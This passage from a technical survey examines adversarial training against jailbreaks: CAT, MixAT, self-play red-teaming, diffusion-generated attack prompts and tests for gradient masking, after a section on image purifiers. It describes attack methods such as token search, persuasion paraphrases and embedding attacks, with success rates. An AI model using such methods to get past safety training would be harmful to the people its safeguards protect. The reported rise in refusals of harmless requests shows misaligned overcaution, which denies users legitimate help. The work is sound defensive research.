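If an undefended purifier is open to attack, it can be trained against attacks along with the classifier. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Global Adversarial Robustness Generalization With Adversarially Trained GAN*, call their version ATGAN. (It is unrelated to AT-GAN, the latent attack described earlier.) A generator G cleans the picture, and a discriminator both labels the result and judges whether it looks like an original. PGD attacks the two networks as one:

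$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\;L\big(D_c(G(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

where D_c is the discriminator's output for the label. Both networks then train on the resulting examples. An extra loss also encourages the generator's output to resemble the original picture.

This is ordinary multi-step adversarial training of a longer classifier. The generator is a short convolutional network, so computing exact gradients through it takes little compute, and training uses the same attack that a white-box attacker would use. This avoids the main fault in early tests of purifiers. But like any classifier, the combined network can still learn a loss surface on which PGD fails to find adversarial examples that exist.

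The designers tested for obfuscated gradients by running PGD for 1,000 steps and by removing the budget.

| Dataset and budget | PGD, 40 or 7 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | PGD, no budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 68.0% | 64.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 58.8% | 56.0% | 0.7% |

ATGAN's designers conclude that its robustness does not result from obfuscated gradients, but their two tests are too weak to support that. Both use PGD, and the feature-scattering network also passed the test with no perturbation budget, even though it masks gradients. The designers report no results for transfer attacks, gradient-free attacks or a second loss function.

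Some of their other results suggest that PGD failed to find some adversarial examples. An ATGAN trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of only 2/255 had 67.8% accuracy at 8/255 and 64.6% at 14/255, which is a suspiciously small drop. It also beat a network trained at 6/255, which had 59.2% accuracy at 8/255, although training on larger changes should normally help against them. The designers ran their masking tests on the network trained at 8/255, not on the one trained at 2/255.

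A more basic problem is that the MNIST attack's stated step size is 1, larger than any of the budgets, which run from 0.1 to 0.5. If that figure is right, the projection sends every pixel with a non-zero gradient to the edge of the budget at each step, so PGD never searches the space in between, and 1,000 steps may be little better than 40. The comparison network, a plain classifier trained with the same attack at 0.3, kept 99.9% accuracy at 0.3 but only 85.7% at 0.15. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so the attack at 0.3 must have missed many adversarial examples. This makes ATGAN's advantage over the classifier hard to interpret.

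The SVHN results are more believable. For the network trained at 8/255, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 45.4% as the attack budget rose from 8/255 to 14/255, and the 1,000-step attack lowered it by only 4 points. ATGAN also beat a plain classifier trained the same way, which kept 57.9% accuracy at 8/255. But on CIFAR-10, ATGAN was less accurate than the plain classifier at every budget tested when both were trained at 8/255.

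## Does the same problem arise when language models are adversarially trained?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can make a pixel in an image slightly brighter, but can only replace tokens in a text or add new ones. The model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and later layers use the embeddings to compute further lists called hidden activations. All these numbers have gradients, so an attack during training can change them directly, although there may be no text that produces the same values.

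The goal of the attack is different too. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, want a chat model to refuse harmful requests however an attacker alters them. Their attack looks for the change that makes a particular harmful answer ŷ most likely, and training then makes that answer less likely and a refusal y more likely:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\delta\in T(x)}\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta),\qquad \min_\theta\;\mathbb E\big[\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)\big]$$

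Here x is the request and T(x) is the set of permitted changes. Another loss, on ordinary conversations, stops the model from refusing everything. In a continuous attack, each embedding can move a short distance, and PGD can search T(x). In a token attack, T(x) might contain every text of a certain length that the attacker could add. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens. Gradients can suggest promising tokens, but the attacker has to run the model on many candidates to find out which work.

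A model can resist continuous attacks on its embeddings but fail against token swaps, or the reverse, without any gradient masking. Suppose a token has the embedding (1, 0), the nearest other token has (0, 1), and the attack budget is 0.1. The two embeddings are about 1.4 apart, so a continuous attack can't reach the second one, and training on such attacks doesn't guarantee that the model resists the swap. Training on token swaps doesn't guarantee resistance to continuous attacks either, because it leaves the model's behavior between token embeddings unconstrained.

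### Training on continuous changes

R2D2, an earlier method by Mazeika and colleagues, trained on token attacks and needed 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for each adversarial example. CAT, the method by Xhonneux and colleagues, takes ten gradient steps on the embeddings, which require ten forward and ten backward passes. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that CAT reduces computation over a whole training run by a factor of at least 299.

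They trained five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. CAT made all five more robust on average against token and rewriting attacks that they had not been trained on, but an attacker model that kept rewriting the request still often succeeded against two of them. One model fine-tuned in the same way but without the attack became no more robust, so the improvement depended on the continuous changes.

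They also trained with a single step as large as the whole perturbation budget, much like the FGSM training that collapses in image classifiers. They reported about the same robustness as with ten steps. Attacking that model with one continuous step and then with many would show more directly whether training had collapsed into gradient masking.

They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under a gradient-guided token search, and concluded that continuous attacks can substitute for token attacks. But their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four data points, and masked gradients could weaken both attacks.

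The R2D2 model had a different failure that was easier to see. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", because it had learned to refuse commands phrased like those in its training data. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed the same problem in their own models, for both harmful and harmless requests. A better gradient search around the same requests would not fix this, because the gap is in the training data.

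Latent adversarial training changes the hidden activations instead of the embeddings. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes this training more efficient by computing attacks on a smaller copy of the model that keeps the most important neurons. Its experiments cover language models used as classifiers, not models that write open-ended answers.

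### Training on text from another model

A second language model can write the training attacks, much as a generator does for images. AdvPrompter and Rainbow Teaming both do this, and developers can then fine-tune another model on the resulting prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues distinguish this from adversarial training proper, because the dataset does not adapt to the model as it learns.

Reinforcement learning can keep the attacker up to date. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model takes turns as attacker and defender. The attacker's prompts stayed varied under this self-play, but when only the attacker learned, they narrowed to a few dominant types, even from 1,000 different starting requests.

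Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for the outcome of each attempt, so the attacker can learn without gradients through the defender's input. Masking those gradients can't disrupt its training as it can an image generator's. Training can still stall if almost every attempt fails, because the attacker then gets little reward to learn from. Variety alone also doesn't show that the attacks are strong.

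For text classifiers, Zhao and Mao (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Training with Perturbed Token Detection for Model Robustness*, combine a generator with the classifier's gradients. Their method, GenerAT, hides some of the words in a text and has a generator fill the gaps:

$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{E(x)}L(\theta,x,y)\big),\qquad \hat x_t\sim p_G\big(\,\cdot\mid x'+\eta\big)$$

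E(x) is the text's embeddings, x′ is the text with gaps, and x̂ₜ is the word that the generator G draws for gap t. The generator and the classifier share an embedding layer, so a gradient step η computed on the classifier also changes which words the generator draws. The classifier then trains to give the original and altered texts similar outputs and to identify the replaced words. Since η is a single FGSM step, a misleading gradient would also push the generator toward the wrong words.

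GenerAT averaged 80.1% accuracy on AdvGLUE, a set of altered texts made with 14 attack methods, compared with 45.7% for the best earlier fine-tuning method. Zhao and Mao took the earlier scores from other papers, and most earlier defences used different base models, which may explain part of the gap. AdvGLUE is also a transfer test. Its texts are fixed in advance, so masking in the classifier cannot weaken them, but the score doesn't show how the classifier would fare against an attack designed for it.

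### Combining text and continuous changes

*MixAT* (2025) applies continuous changes on top of paraphrases. Its set of permitted inputs is

$$\mathcal N(x)=\big\{x'+\delta\;:\;x'\in\mathcal R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\big\}$$

where 𝓡(x) contains paraphrases of the request x, which another language model writes using 40 persuasion strategies. By default, half of the training batches start from a paraphrase and half from the plain request, and all receive a continuous attack. The table gives results for Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. The attack columns show the percentage of 40 harmful requests for which the attack obtained a harmful answer, so lower is better. The last column uses 250 harmless requests that test for needless refusals.

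| Trained on | Paraphrases | Attacker model | Token search | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Token search (R2D2) | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Continuous changes (CAT) | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Paraphrases or continuous changes | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
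| Continuous changes on paraphrases | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| The same, plus some token search | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

The model trained on token search resisted it completely, but paraphrases succeeded against it 65% of the time. Training on paraphrases had nearly the reverse effect. Token search, which follows the model's gradients, succeeded on 55% of requests against the paraphrase-trained model, so those gradients were not fully masked. The training had not covered that kind of attack, much as training on latent image attacks leaves a classifier vulnerable to pixel attacks.

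With 40 requests, one answer changes a score by 2.5 points. The text of *MixAT* gives the combined method's worst-case figure as 12.5%, while its results table gives 15%, a difference of one request. The differences between papers are larger. Xhonneux and colleagues report that an attacker model succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, while *MixAT* reports 7.5% and 42.5% for what appear to be the same two models. Neither paper explains the reversal, so a single result from an attacker model is weak evidence about which defence is better.

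Language models, like image classifiers, need to be trained on attacks that are updated as the model changes. When all the training attacks came from the original model, worst-case attack success rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B.

Combined training took about two hours on one high-end graphics card for Zephyr-7B, and 16 hours with token search added. Refusals rose more in the other models. After combined training, Llama-3-8B answered 40.0% of the harmless requests, down from 98.0%. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 99.2% to 40.4%, and Qwen2.5-32B from 98.8% to 47.2%. A model that refuses this many harmless requests will resist some attacks simply because it refuses so often.

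### Generated prompts from a diffusion model

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, use a generator to find requests that the original dataset lacks. Their generator is a diffusion language model, which can fill in a prompt when given the answer. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 that worked best on the target model, and applied continuous attacks to them during training. They tested the result on 100 behaviours from another collection, with these rates of attack success for Llama-3-8B:

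| Trained on | Token search | Random edits | Diffusion prompts | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous changes (CAT) | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Paraphrases, token search and continuous changes | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Continuous changes on diffusion prompts | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

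The third row is the strongest version from *MixAT*, which had a worst-case attack success rate of 15% on Llama-3-8B in its own tests. A new kind of prompt raised that to 77%. Training on generated prompts alone left the model vulnerable to random edits, which succeeded 88% of the time. Adding continuous changes to the training protected it against those edits, so the generator and the gradient search helped against different attacks. The comparison favours Hu and colleagues' method because the attack that separates it from the others uses the same kind of generator as its training.

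They also derive a bound on how much a generator's imperfections matter. Let R be the average worst-case loss over real prompts that lead to harmful answers, and R_G the same average over generated ones. If the loss never exceeds M in size, and the two distributions of prompts for a given answer differ by at most τ on average (in total variation, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of prompts), then

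$$|R-R_G|\le 2M\tau$$

Both averages use the true maximum loss within the budget, not the loss that the training attack finds. The bound therefore covers prompts missing from the training set, but not cases where the attack fails to find that maximum.

### Explicit tests for masking

Few studies directly test language models for masking. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest test in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, using text classifiers, not chat models. They changed a classifier's confidence by dividing its logits by a constant T, the temperature. Like the logit rescaling described earlier, this leaves the classifier's decisions and adversarial examples unchanged, but it can hide an attack's progress from the attacker.

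Suppose a classifier with two labels has logits of 4 and 1, and replacing a word changes them to 3 and 1.5. At temperature T = 1, the probability of the first label falls from 95% to 82%, so the attacker can see that the replacement helped. At T = 0.05, that probability rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic both before and after the replacement.

To undo this, Raina and colleagues chose a new temperature that made the probabilities fit the correct labels on held-out texts. They ran the attack on a copy of the classifier that used this temperature, then tested the altered texts on the original. The table shows accuracy on film reviews under two attacks, one that replaces words and one that changes characters.

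| Classifier | Word attack | After recalibration | Character attack | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.4% | – | 20.1% | – |
| Ordinary training, low temperature | 59.3% | 20.5% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| PGD training on embeddings | 26.7% | – | 26.1% | – |
| The same, with normalized gradients | 64.5% | 25.2% | 67.0% | 25.7% |
| DDi adversarial training | 61.1% | 23.1% | 66.7% | 22.9% |

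DDi is a published form of adversarial training that normalizes the gradients it uses to update the classifier. This step made the classifier almost 100% confident in nearly every answer, and accuracy under attack appeared to triple. Recalibrating the classifier removed almost all of the gain. Normalizing the gradients had the same effect without adversarial training, so the apparent gain came from overconfidence. Standard PGD training on embeddings gave a real but small improvement of about 6 points.

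The ballot classifiers described earlier masked their gradients in a similar way, but here the problem also affects attacks that use only the classifier's output probabilities, so a gradient-free attack of this kind would not be a reliable check. Examples transferred from an ordinary classifier lowered DDi's accuracy, but less than recalibration did.

Raina and colleagues leave generative language models to future work, and the main experiments in the three studies of chat models described above do not include an equivalent test. However, in the tests from *MixAT*, an attacker model that used no gradients succeeded against Llama-3-8B trained with CAT 70.0% of the time, compared with 7.5% for gradient-guided token search. For images, such a result would suggest masking, but here the attacker model can rewrite the whole request, while token search only adds to it. The attacker model also succeeded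 more often against the undefended Llama-3-8B (67.5% against 47.5%).

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) comes closer to a fair comparison. Circuit breakers are a defence that changes a model's internal response to harmful content. Their designers had reported high robustness to continuous attacks with no limit on perturbation size, one of the warning signs described earlier. After a few simple changes to the attack, it succeeded every time. The first attack had therefore missed harmful perturbations that existed, but poor attack settings could explain that as well as masked gradients could.

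A fairer test for chat models would compare gradient-guided search, gradient-free search and transferred examples, all restricted to the same set of permitted texts. Recalibrating the model's token probabilities before each attack would also check for the effect that Raina and colleagues found.
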